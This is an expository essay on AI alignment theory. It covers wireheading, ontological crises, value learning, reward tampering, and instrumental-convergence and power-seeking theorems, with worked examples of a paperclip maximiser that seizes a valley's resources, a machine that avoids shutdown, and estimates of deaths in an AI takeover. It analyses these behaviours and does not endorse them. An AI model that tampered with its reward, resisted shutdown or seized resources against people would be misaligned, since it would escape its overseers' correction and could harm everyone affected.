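Hibbard tested the idea on a toy world with three on–off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent scores a point whenever it matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, which is a simple delusion box. The variables follow a fixed rule, but at each step there is a 1% chance that they depart from it, so an agent that blinds itself guesses less and less accurately. The agent's model predicts this, so it doesn't use the box. Hibbard argues from examples and doesn't give a general proof. He also notes that in a fully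 predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

The function still scores a description, much as a chess program scores the board in its memory. Before acting, however, the planner uses its current model to predict what would happen if it edited its records, and a good model predicts that the number of real paperclips would stay the same. The scores therefore follow the world as closely as the model does. When the model is wrong, the planner behaves wrongly too. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

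The builder, however, has to write the function before the machine has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing specifications, such as text descriptions or pictures, which software later matches to something in the model. A utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy" works only if the software can find John Smith and his health in the model. It may find nothing that fits, or several things. Hibbard thought designers could make their descriptions flexible enough for the physical world, but his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), predicts that future systems will learn models too complex for people to understand, which suggests this would be harder. Everitt and Hutter add that if the model is a neural network whose states its designers can't interpret, writing a good function of those states by hand may be very hard.

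Engineers might solve this by designing the model to contain the right variables. A commenter on the forum post *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function* suggested this, noting that a hand-coded physics simulation would probably have a data structure for grains of sand. For a mostly learned model, the commenter suggested building in the geometry of physical space, so that engineers could look up what the model places at a given location and work out which variables represent sand. Another reader asked what would happen if the designers' assumptions about sand were slightly wrong. The commenter agreed that bad assumptions would harm any method, and that simulating the whole world in such detail was computationally infeasible.

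### When the machine's ontology changes

Even a perfect match may not last, because a learning machine can change its ontology, the set of objects and categories its world model uses to describe the world. The old goal may then have no clear meaning in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

Arbital's example is a machine meant to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to specify because it consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their machine represents each atom by a type number and a list of the types of atoms it is bonded to, with carbon as type 6 and hydrogen as type 1. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four 6s. A carbon atom inside a diamond, with the list 6, 6,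 6, 6, adds one to the score, while the carbon atom in methane, with the list 1, 1, 1, 1, adds nothing.

The machine then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and no objects of type 6. The function still runs, but it returns 0 for every future the planner considers, including one full of diamonds.

The machine's next action depends on whether it still gives any probability to the old physics. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that the world is made of nuclei and electrons. Every action scores 0 in those worlds, so its choice depends entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that atoms are basic after all. In that case, something must be producing the evidence for nuclear physics. Arbital suggests a gigantic computer, itself made of basic atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the machine's webcam. The machine would then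 act to increase the expected amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do to our own universe.

A chemist could quickly fix the function by replacing "object of type 6" with "nucleus with six protons". The hard part is getting the machine to make such repairs by itself, in the way its builders would want, each time its model changes. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and lists it as an open problem with no candidate formula. A repair can also require a judgement about what matters. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but bonds in the same way, so somebody has to decide whether it counts. *Diamond maximizer*, a forum entry on the same thought experiment, allows any number of neutrons in its definition, which settles that case in advance, but nobody can do the same for cases that depend on undiscovered physics.

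de Blanc tried to automate the translation. His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. His method looks for a pair of mappings between the models such that each model can predict, through the mappings, what the other predicts about movements and sensor readings. The computer matched the two ends of the corridor correctly and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as anyone would hope. But the best of ten runs produced this result, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. His two corridors also have much the same structure, whereas atoms and quantum fields do not.

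New physics is a clear example of the problem, but Arbital expects the problem to arise much sooner, when a machine merely finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. One commenter there objected that the whole difficulty comes from writing the goal directly in terms of the machine's own categories. If a machine learned from its perceptions what a programmer is, the commenter argued, the same process could teach it what a programmer is under a new physics. This is a strong objection to hand-written goals, but the machine then has to learn the right concepts. A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* describes one way this learning could fail. If the learning process strongly favours simple translations from the machine's model into human terms, it may rule out the correct one, because the correct one may have to translate from a very large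 and sophisticated model.

### Learning the function from examples

Perhaps the builder should have the machine learn the utility function instead of writing it. In Dewey's 2011 proposal for value learning, the machine starts with many candidate utility functions and a probability for each. According to *value learners and wireheading*, the machine scores each possible future history with all the candidates, weighting each candidate by the probability it would have if that history came about. It then picks the action with the highest expected score.

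Suppose a sandwich delivery drone assigns a 70% probability to its customer wanting lunch at work and 30% to the customer wanting it at home. A correct delivery scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so flying straight to work scores 0.7 on average. If asking first lowers the score by 0.1 and always gets a true answer, asking scores 0.9. The drone therefore does better by finding out what its customer wants, which no fixed function would make it do.

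The weak point of having a machine learn its utility function from evidence is that the machine can influence the evidence. Everitt and Hutter give an example from chess. The agent has two candidate utility functions. The correct one, to which it gives a probability of 2/3, scores a lost game as −1, and the other scores it as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The agent can keep the game neutral, or it can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to show 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under the correct function, so the agent would then be certain of the wrong one. Losing is worth 1 under the wrong function, and keeping the game neutral is worth 0, so the agent loses on purpose.

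Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe match those predicted by its current beliefs about the candidates. After tampering, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but its beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids tampering. Losing on purpose then has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than 0, so the agent keeps playing. It can still learn, because the rule restricts only what it expects to observe, and what it actually observes can change its beliefs.

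In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward agent always chose to falsify its reward. The agent under the rule had only honest states available in most settings. Everitt and Hutter proved their result for a single action followed by a single reward, and they left the ontology problem open. The rule also does not protect against mistakes in the list of candidates, such as a list that omits the correct function. A value learner might also tamper with things other than the sensor. *Embedded Agency* raises the possibility that such a machine would drug people to make its job easier.

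### A strong planner and a learned score

The more practical method is to train a neural network on outcomes that people have scored and let the planner use the network's output as the utility. Neural networks are good at concepts that people can't define precisely, and builders can correct mistakes by adding examples. If they train this network and the world model in similar ways, the scores may improve as the world model does.

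But the network's scores are reliable only for outcomes fairly similar to its examples, and a planner also considers other outcomes. It looks for the plan with the highest score, which may be a good plan or one the network has overrated. Suppose the best accurately scored plan gets 10, and the network wrongly gives one plan in 10,000 a score of 50. A planner that examines ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such an error. One that examines 100,000 is more than 99.99% likely to find one and will then choose it, so better search makes the problem worse. The planner exploits errors in the world model in the same way, by choosing plans whose good results exist only in the prediction. This can happen even with a perfect utility function.

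Researchers disagree about how a machine that maximised a learned score would behave. Some think it would become incoherent because its plans would fit the noise in the score, as a bad statistical model fits the noise in its data. The quality of the score would then limit how effectively the machine could pursue anything. Others argue that maximising the expected value of any utility function is coherent, however odd the function. For example, a learned score might break down into one that depends only on sensor readings, and AIXI is a theoretical example of an agent that can pursue high readings consistently.

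The opposing view seems right about a score that stays fixed. If the network always overrates the same kind of outcome and the machine can bring that outcome about, the machine will pursue it steadily. Incoherence is more likely if continual retraining keeps changing the errors, or if the machine can't produce the overrated outcomes, but builders can't count on either.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason to expect failure. It argues that a machine that ignored everything except its utility measure would face the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of countless facts and options are relevant. The machine would have a vast number of sequences of steps to evaluate, especially if it had open-ended aims such as acquiring resources. The paper concludes that such a machine is astronomically unlikely to achieve what it would need to exterminate humanity. This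 is a good argument against a planner that tries to evaluate everything. But chess programs play superbly by ignoring most of the possible sequences of moves, which are also far too numerous to examine. An AI can likewise use a utility function to define success, and learned habits and rules of thumb to choose which plans to consider.

### Whether formal results apply to real machines

The forum post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* draws a more radical conclusion. It asks how anyone would give a machine even a foolish goal, such as a utility of 1 if its owner has coffee and 0 otherwise, and objects to five answers. Defining "having coffee" by the positions of atoms is like defining a cat by the properties of pixels. Training by feedback doesn't install a function that anyone chose beforehand. An order in English works only if the machine already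 turns English into goals and is motivated to pursue them, and an order in a formal language works only if someone has already formalised "I have coffee". Human beings don't prove that specifying such a function is possible either, because a person who resolved to maximise coffee would fall back on an intuitive idea of having it. The post argues that if nobody can specify such a function, theorems about what machines with given utility functions will do, for instance when they have an off switch, don't matter in practice.

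One commenter agreed that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in relating formal preferences to the real world, and named ontology identification as the problem to solve. The commenter also mentioned indirect normativity, which means defining the goal through a process that would work out the right answer instead of stating the answer directly. Another commenter pointed out that programmers already specify goals that a program achieves without understanding them, as when AlphaGo wins at Go or a script inserts a record into a database. The post's author accepted this for formal systems but asked again about coffee.

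Theorems that predict danger carry over to real machines more easily than theorems that guarantee safety, because they can apply even when nobody can write down the machine's utility function. For example, a theorem that every maximiser of a certain kind will resist being switched off applies to any machine that behaves like such a maximiser, even if its function came out of training. But a theorem that a machine with one particular function will be safe is of little use until somebody can install that function.

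### What a builder can do today

A team that wanted to build a paperclip maximiser now could come fairly close within a single factory. Engineers could write a model of the plant by hand, with a variable for the number of paperclips in each bin, and have a planner maximise the total. That total would track the number of real paperclips as long as the sensors worked and the model stayed accurate. The model would not cover paperclips after a lorry took them out of the factory.

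To count paperclips anywhere, the team could have a language model read a description of each predicted outcome and estimate the number of paperclips in it. That partly answers the coffee post's complaint about giving orders in English, since the language model already has a serviceable concept of a paperclip and ordinary code can pass its estimates to the planner. But the estimates are a learned score, and a strong planner could find descriptions that the language model gets wrong. The team could test the score on many outcomes, but not on every outcome a planner might come up with. None of the methods described here would let the team write code that counts real paperclips and show that it will keep counting them after the machine changes its picture of the world.

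## Why a maximiser would use people as material

Suppose a team overcame these problems and built a very capable maximiser whose utility function does track the number of real paperclips. The function gives people no weight, but that alone is no reason to expect harm. The chess engine Stockfish gives people no weight either, and it is harmless. The worry also depends on the premise that a machine with a goal unrelated to people would still try to take the things people need to live.

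### Resources as a means to almost any goal

The best-known argument for that premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because intelligent systems, unless carefully designed, will have certain drives, including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently.

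The word "drive" is slightly misleading, because nobody has to build in an urge. The planner in the paperclip factory might compare a plan that starts making paperclips at once with one that builds a power station first. If the world model predicts that building the power station will eventually yield more paperclips, the planner picks that plan. It would probably make the same choice if the utility function counted staples or cured patients. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as resources a machine could use for almost any goal, in the form of extra hardware, backups and protection. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and consumes the Earth to build computers for the job. Bostrom later refined the idea into the thesis of instrumental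 convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means.

These incentives depend on what the machine predicts. A paperclip maximiser protects itself only if it expects fewer paperclips in a world without it, and it would let somebody scrap it if it expected a better paperclip machine to take its place.

People might know that a machine far more intelligent than they are will end up with most of the available energy without knowing how it will do so. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses chess to make this point, in reply to some critics' objection that nobody can predict what such a mind would do. A weak player can't predict a strong program's next move, but can predict with great confidence that the program will win.

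### Material and obstacle

A machine like this could have two reasons to kill people. It could put their bodies, land and sunlight to other uses, and they might otherwise switch it off, change its goal or build a rival.

Human bodies are nearly worthless as material. A body holds very roughly 500 megajoules of chemical energy, so all eight billion hold about as much as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 25 seconds. They make up less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass. A machine would gain far more from the places where people live than from the atoms in Yudkowsky's line. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it stores on the order of 100 million. Burning all the living matter would give a one-time yield of about ten days' worth of sunlight. A machine that covered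 the fields with solar panels, or overheated the oceans with waste heat from its factories, would kill people even if it had no use for their bodies.

How much a machine gains by removing people as an obstacle depends on how likely they are to interfere and how much it would lose if they did, not on how much energy they contain. Soares has pointed out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. This danger is greatest while the machine is still fairly weak, but a more capable machine can use more of what people have.

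### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into mathematics. Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent takes an action in every region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and the action there. The agent also has a stock of resources, which can include technology as well as matter and energy. It divides the stock among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions are possible there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent halts after as many steps as it likes, and its utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

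U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent carries out whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term in the total is the same whatever state the region is in. Regions affect one another only through the stock of resources, so the agent would act in such a region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action non-null if it produces resources that the agent did not put in. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and yields something new at least once. Their example is solar panels, which cost energy to make and later repay it. (The formal definition is stricter than the example, because it requires every single step to give back what it used.)

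The main theorem concerns a region *i* to which the agent is indifferent. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from *i*. Suppose there is a cheap lunch in *i* and a plan for the other regions such that:

1. the lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves free at the time;
2. the lunch yields the extra resources that the plan needs, by the time the plan needs them;
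3. the plan achieves a total greater than *u*.

Then every optimal plan includes at least one non-null action in region *i*.

The proof is short. A plan that gets nothing from region *i* scores at most *u* in the other regions, plus a constant for region *i* itself. The lunch and the plan for the other regions together score more than *u*, plus the same constant, so no plan that leaves the region's resources alone is optimal. If the extra resources would be of no use, a weaker theorem still applies. Taking them doesn't lower the agent's total, so at least one optimal plan takes them. Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δ*u* be the gap between the best and worst scores the agent gives to the region's possible states. If the plan for the other regions scores more than *u* + Δ*u*, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region.

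Picking up a fallen branch for fuel would count as "at least one non-null action", and that is far less than stripping a region bare. But the same reasoning applies to whatever is left, as long as more resources would improve the result elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this in a toy universe where each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It scores points for 1s in every region except one. If the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every optimal plan destroys all the bits there, or all but one. In a region where 1s do score points, the agent turns bits into 1s and destroys the rest, so anyone who preferred a different pattern loses it too.

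### A factory and a valley

A version with paperclips has two regions, a factory and a valley. In the factory, the machine starts with 10 units of energy, and each unit makes one paperclip, worth one unit of utility. People live in the valley, whose crops, forests and buildings contain 50 units of energy. To harvest them, the machine must commit 4 of its own units, which it gets back with the harvest. The people need 20 of the valley's units to survive. The table shows the machine's total utility for three weights on their survival.

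| What the machine does | Paperclips | Total if survival counts 0 | Total if it counts 10 | Total if it counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the valley alone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Takes the 30 units people can spare | 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Takes all 50 units | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the utility function gives no weight to human survival, the machine takes everything. The theorem's conditions hold because the factory can spare 4 units for one step, the harvest supplies the 50 extra units, and 60 is more than 10. The deaths don't lower the total, so nothing offsets the gain from the extra paperclips.

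A weight of 10 doesn't save anyone. With a weight of 30, the machine takes what people can spare and leaves them alive. The theorem about agents that care somewhat applies here, since 60 is more than 10 + 30, and the machine does take resources from the valley, as the theorem predicts. But nobody dies, so the theorem alone doesn't predict deaths. People survive only if the weight is above 20, the number of paperclips the machine could make from the energy that keeps them alive. Even then, the machine leaves them only what they need to survive, because their survival is all that its utility function counts, and takes everything else.

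In this much simplified model, the agent knows the result of every action in advance and loses nothing by waiting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their theorems may be of little use for predicting which strategies a limited machine would find. They also place the agent outside its universe, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. The model includes people only through their effect on the resources the agent uses and gains by acting in their region. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, counts the model among several attempts to prove that artificial agents will seek power.

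### What sparing the Earth would cost

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a machine can use both the asteroid belt and the Earth, and that it will use the Earth as long as the resources there are worth more to it than the resources it uses to get them.

For a machine with access to the whole Sun, they are worth very little. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Imagine that the machine has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and can either leave a gap so that sunlight reaches the Earth or close it. Let its utility be

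U = (share of the Sun's output it uses) + *w* × (1 if humanity survives, 0 if not)

The maximiser gains about 0.00000000045 by closing the gap, so it closes the gap if *w* is zero. If *w* is one billionth, it leaves the gap open, because humanity's survival is then worth about twice as much as the lost sunlight.

One billionth of the Sun's entire output is a lot of energy. If a paperclip takes 20 kilojoules to make, the sunlight that falls on the Earth could power the making of nearly 9 trillion paperclips a second. A machine that valued humanity's survival at a fixed trillion paperclips would sacrifice humanity for about a ninth of a second of that sunlight. A tiny weight on humanity's survival is enough to protect people only if it is a share of what the machine can get, so that it grows with the machine's opportunities.

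The calculation also changes while the Earth is the machine's only base. Suppose sparing people means giving up a tenth of the energy the machine could collect here. If the machine cares only about this year's energy, *w* has to exceed 1/10 of that total, whereas a share of less than a billionth was enough before.

A patient machine would care more about the delay. If its industry doubles in size every year, starting a tenth smaller sets it back by log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. Eight weeks is about 1.5 parts in ten billion of a billion years of sunlight, which is even less than the loss from the gap. But if the machine values everything half as much for each year it has to wait, the delay loses it a tenth of the total value, and *w* has to exceed 1/10 again.

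Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would lose the machines well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Greenblatt makes exceptions for impatient machines and for a race between AIs that can't coordinate, in which any AI that spared people might fall behind. It is uncertain how long Earth would remain their only base. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more careful thought about what building a Dyson sphere would take.

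### Whether the machine would pay

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of the machine's resources, but denies that this will save anyone. He compares the machine to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who won't send $77 to any given stranger who asks, even though $77 is only about one part in 2.2 billion of a $170 billion fortune. The small size of the share matters only if the machine has a reason to give it up, and a machine with *w* at zero has none. One reader suggested a kinder comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earns its owner $77 a year and makes it vastly bigger, and the old owner asks for $77 a year to avoid starving. A real billionaire might well agree, but he would do so out of human sympathy, which the paperclip maximiser lacks.

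People might try to buy the sunlight instead. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the law compares trade with no trade and assumes that both parties keep what they own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that their agent will trade only while trade brings in more than force does. Suppose the people of the valley kept all 50 units and could do work worth 15 paperclips to the machine. Trade would then give the machine 25 paperclips in all, while seizing everything would give it 60, minus whatever it lost in overcoming resistance. It would trade only if that loss were more than 35 paperclips. Trade therefore protects people only if they can resist strongly enough to make seizure worth less than trade, and they could not do that against a very capable machine.

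Being useful to the AI would not protect people much either. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that values symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Even when a living thing is the best available source of something, as chickens are of eggs, people may keep it in a factory farm. The page concludes that an AI will keep people alive and well only if it cares about them at least a little.

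Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks a real AI may well care that little bit. His argument is about whether the AIs people build will give humanity a weight of exactly zero, so it doesn't contradict the theorems. Humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, and he estimates that they devote far more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. AIs learn to imitate humans, and their training rewards them for seeming kind. A mind with many messy preferences is also more likely to have some kindness among them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is only about $100, and people spend more than that on many causes they barely care about.

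Soares replies that most ways of caring about people don't leave them as they are. A machine might prefer altered humans, or grant wishes that ruin the people who make them. Another critic argued that an AI that picked up a trace of kindness from humans could just as easily pick up a trace of pleasure in others' suffering, and that the result might be worse than death.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that AIs with messy, learned preferences would certainly kill everyone for resources. It doesn't apply to a maximiser whose coded utility function leaves people out, because that function doesn't include even slight kindness towards them. People's only remaining hope would be that someone else rewards the maximiser for keeping them alive. Redwood Research mentions that aliens it meets later might do this.

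### When people can interfere

A machine that spared people would give up some sunlight and also risk their interference. If leaving them alive carried a one-in-a-million chance that they would ruin all its plans, its expected loss would be a millionth of everything. That is about 2,200 times the value of the Earth's sunlight to a machine with the whole Sun, and a weight of one billionth on sparing people would be far too small to outweigh it. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could push the risk below one in a billion with less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch all of them closely enough. Christiano seems right about a machine that already controls the solar system, but a machine still fighting for control of the Earth can't spare resources so easily.

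Even people who expect AIs to have some concern for humans predict many deaths if AIs seize power. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die, and that there is a 25% chance of extinction. He attributes 15 percentage points of that chance to industrial expansion and most of the rest to the takeover itself and to AIs that actively want people dead. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, puts the expected share of deaths at about 89%. He doubts that people would die passively as a by-product of industry. He thinks that if they saw the oceans were about to boil away, they would fight, and either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them.

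## How many goals the resource argument covers

The calculations for the valley and the Dyson sphere started from a utility function that somebody had already written down. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is his attempt to predict part of a future machine's behaviour even if people don't know what it will value. He argues that some means are convergent, meaning that they would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

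The definition doesn't specify how wide the range of goals is. There are infinitely many possible goals, so anyone who claims that "most" of them favour survival needs a way to measure what share of them do.

### Counting by shuffling rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to study how many goals the resource argument covers. They use a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite list of states, in which the agent's action determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as that world allows. Reward therefore serves as a utility function here, though it doesn't necessarily do so in a trained network.

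Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to a single end state, Off, or stay on and choose among three end states, A, B and C. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches and collects that state's fixed reward at every step. If the machine maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, its choice depends only on the rewards of the end states.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, say 5, 3, 2 and 1, to the four end states. The machine always heads for the state with the 5. That state is Off in 6 of the assignments, and the machine stays on in the other 18.

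Turner and colleagues call such a family of shuffled reward functions an orbit. Every reward function belongs to one, so they can define "most" without counting an infinite set. An action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many functions as the alternative is. The proof pairs each function that makes shutdown optimal with one that makes staying on optimal. If Off has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of Off and A gives A the highest reward, so the machine stays on. No two functions share a partner, so shutdown can't be optimal for a majority. This pairing works only if the possibilities that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of those that the other opens up, which is the symmetry the theorem requires.

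Swapping Off with B or with C gives two more partners, so the majority is at least three to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove a bound of this kind for a toy environment in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggest that dying immediately in Pac-Man would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

The "power" in the first paper's title is also a number:

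Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal policy collects from state *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets regardless of what it does next. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts a total into an amount per step. Over the 24 assignments, Off has a power of (5 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.75, and the state in which the machine is still on has a power of 18/24 × 5 + 6/24 × 3 = 4.5. Power here means the ability to achieve many different things, so an agent can have a lot of it without controlling anybody.

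### What the theorem assumes

The result about end states applies to patient agents. Suppose A, B and C each take two steps longer to reach than Off, the machine earns nothing on the way, and every step of delay halves a reward. The reward of 5 is then worth only 1.25 if it is at A, B or C, so the machine stays on only when Off has the reward of 1. Off has that reward in 6 of the 24 assignments, so most assignments now favour shutdown.

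The model also represents shutdown as a single state, although the world continues after a machine stops, and some possible futures are better than others by the machine's utility function. The model does accurately reflect that a machine can no longer choose among those futures once it is off.

The theorem also assumes optimal play. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents", but no real system plays optimally outside simple settings. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing its target changes its choices to match. A machine that always headed for the second-best end state would meet this condition and would also stay on in 18 of the 24 assignments. The majority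 comes from the number of end states on each side and has little to do with the machine's skill.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the analysis to learned goals. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports, they argue formally that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also repeats Turner's caution that trained systems do not necessarily optimise reward. Turner went further in a later forum comment, conceding to a critic that reasoning from optimal policies at all had been a mistake. He still thought the theorems were informative about an agent that plans using a utility function inside it. An explicit maximiser with a coded utility function is such an agent, so his concession weakens the argument less for an explicit maximiser than for a trained network.

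### Random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, but reaches a much less worrying conclusion. Gallow imagines drawing the agent's desires at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. For any two plans, the agent is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second, so it is no more likely to prefer seizing resources to dancing the Macarena than the reverse.

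Gallow finds three biases in an agent's choices. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to lead to one outcome may have a very high or very low expected utility, but an act that could lead to any of a hundred outcomes has an expected utility near the middle, so it rarely comes out best. The second bias is towards keeping the agent's present desires. The third is towards choices that allow more choices later. If an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, the best of the ten is probably among the nine, so the agent will probably wait.

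The third bias resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive to survive. For example, a machine might choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it lives. If its desires are drawn at random and it commits to a whole plan at the start, it will probably play roulette, because far more of the possible plans begin that way. Gallow also stresses that the biases may be very small. People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but any given person is still very unlikely to choose 500,000,000.

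Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on a forum, where a commenter found what seems to me its central gap. The commenter argued that the even odds hold between two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence concerns the first step that the best plans share.

The four end states illustrate the difference. Off is as likely to beat each of A, B, and C as to lose to it, but the best plan begins with staying on in 18 of the 24 cases.

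Gallow answered that two biases pull in opposite directions in such cases. Plans that begin with better technology, for example, may be more numerous, but they may also leave more to chance, and Gallow didn't know which bias was stronger. The commenter then proposed an example with neither bias. In a small version of it, a machine has 100 steps to move a number from 0 towards a target somewhere between −10 and 10. If it moves by 0.01 at a time, it can get no further than 1 in either direction, which covers a tenth of the targets. If it spends the first step on technology that lets it move by 0.1, it can reach 9.9 in either direction and get close to nearly all the targets. It has the same two moves at each step, up or down, and nothing depends on chance. The commenter is right about worlds like this one, and Gallow's even odds don't count against convergence there.

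Other readers objected to the random draw. One said the desires shouldn't be independent, since an agent that values one world will usually value similar worlds too. Another argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often actual training produces them, and that it is far from obvious that those goals are dangerous. Gallow replied that an even-handed draw is the most charitable reading of a thesis about unknown goals, and that anyone who disagrees should propose a better one. That reply works against people who rest their case on "most possible goals", but neither Gallow's draw nor Turner's shuffles can be used to forecast what a laboratory will build.

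### When options have no ranking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on special assumptions, such as rewards that add up over time or a universe of separate regions. His framework covers any finite tree of choices and chance events, and any agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function over the final outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws the utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no function. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals.

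An example with ten possible outcomes shows how the ranking can fail. A modest option guarantees that the machine can choose between two of them. A gamble gives it a 50% chance to choose among all ten and a 50% chance of getting one at random.

Suppose the machine's utility function assigns 1 to exactly one of the ten outcomes and 0 to the rest. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The modest option is worth 1 if it includes the right outcome and 0 otherwise, so the gamble is better for eight of the ten possible goals. Now suppose the utility function assigns 0 to exactly one outcome and 1 to the other nine. The modest option is worth 1, since at least one of its two outcomes is worth 1, while the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The modest option is therefore better for all ten possible goals. Which option gives the machine more power depends on whether few or many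 outcomes would satisfy its goal.

Being able to choose any of the ten outcomes with certainty would be at least as good as either option for every goal. This is why Tarsney finds convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This exception is uncomfortable because people most want to predict what a machine in that position would do. But a machine would normally have to make many smaller choices before it reached that position, and convergence is a weaker guide to those.

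### From useful to catastrophic

Even a machine that would benefit from power might not take it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal realisation*: some things would help an agent to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
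- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

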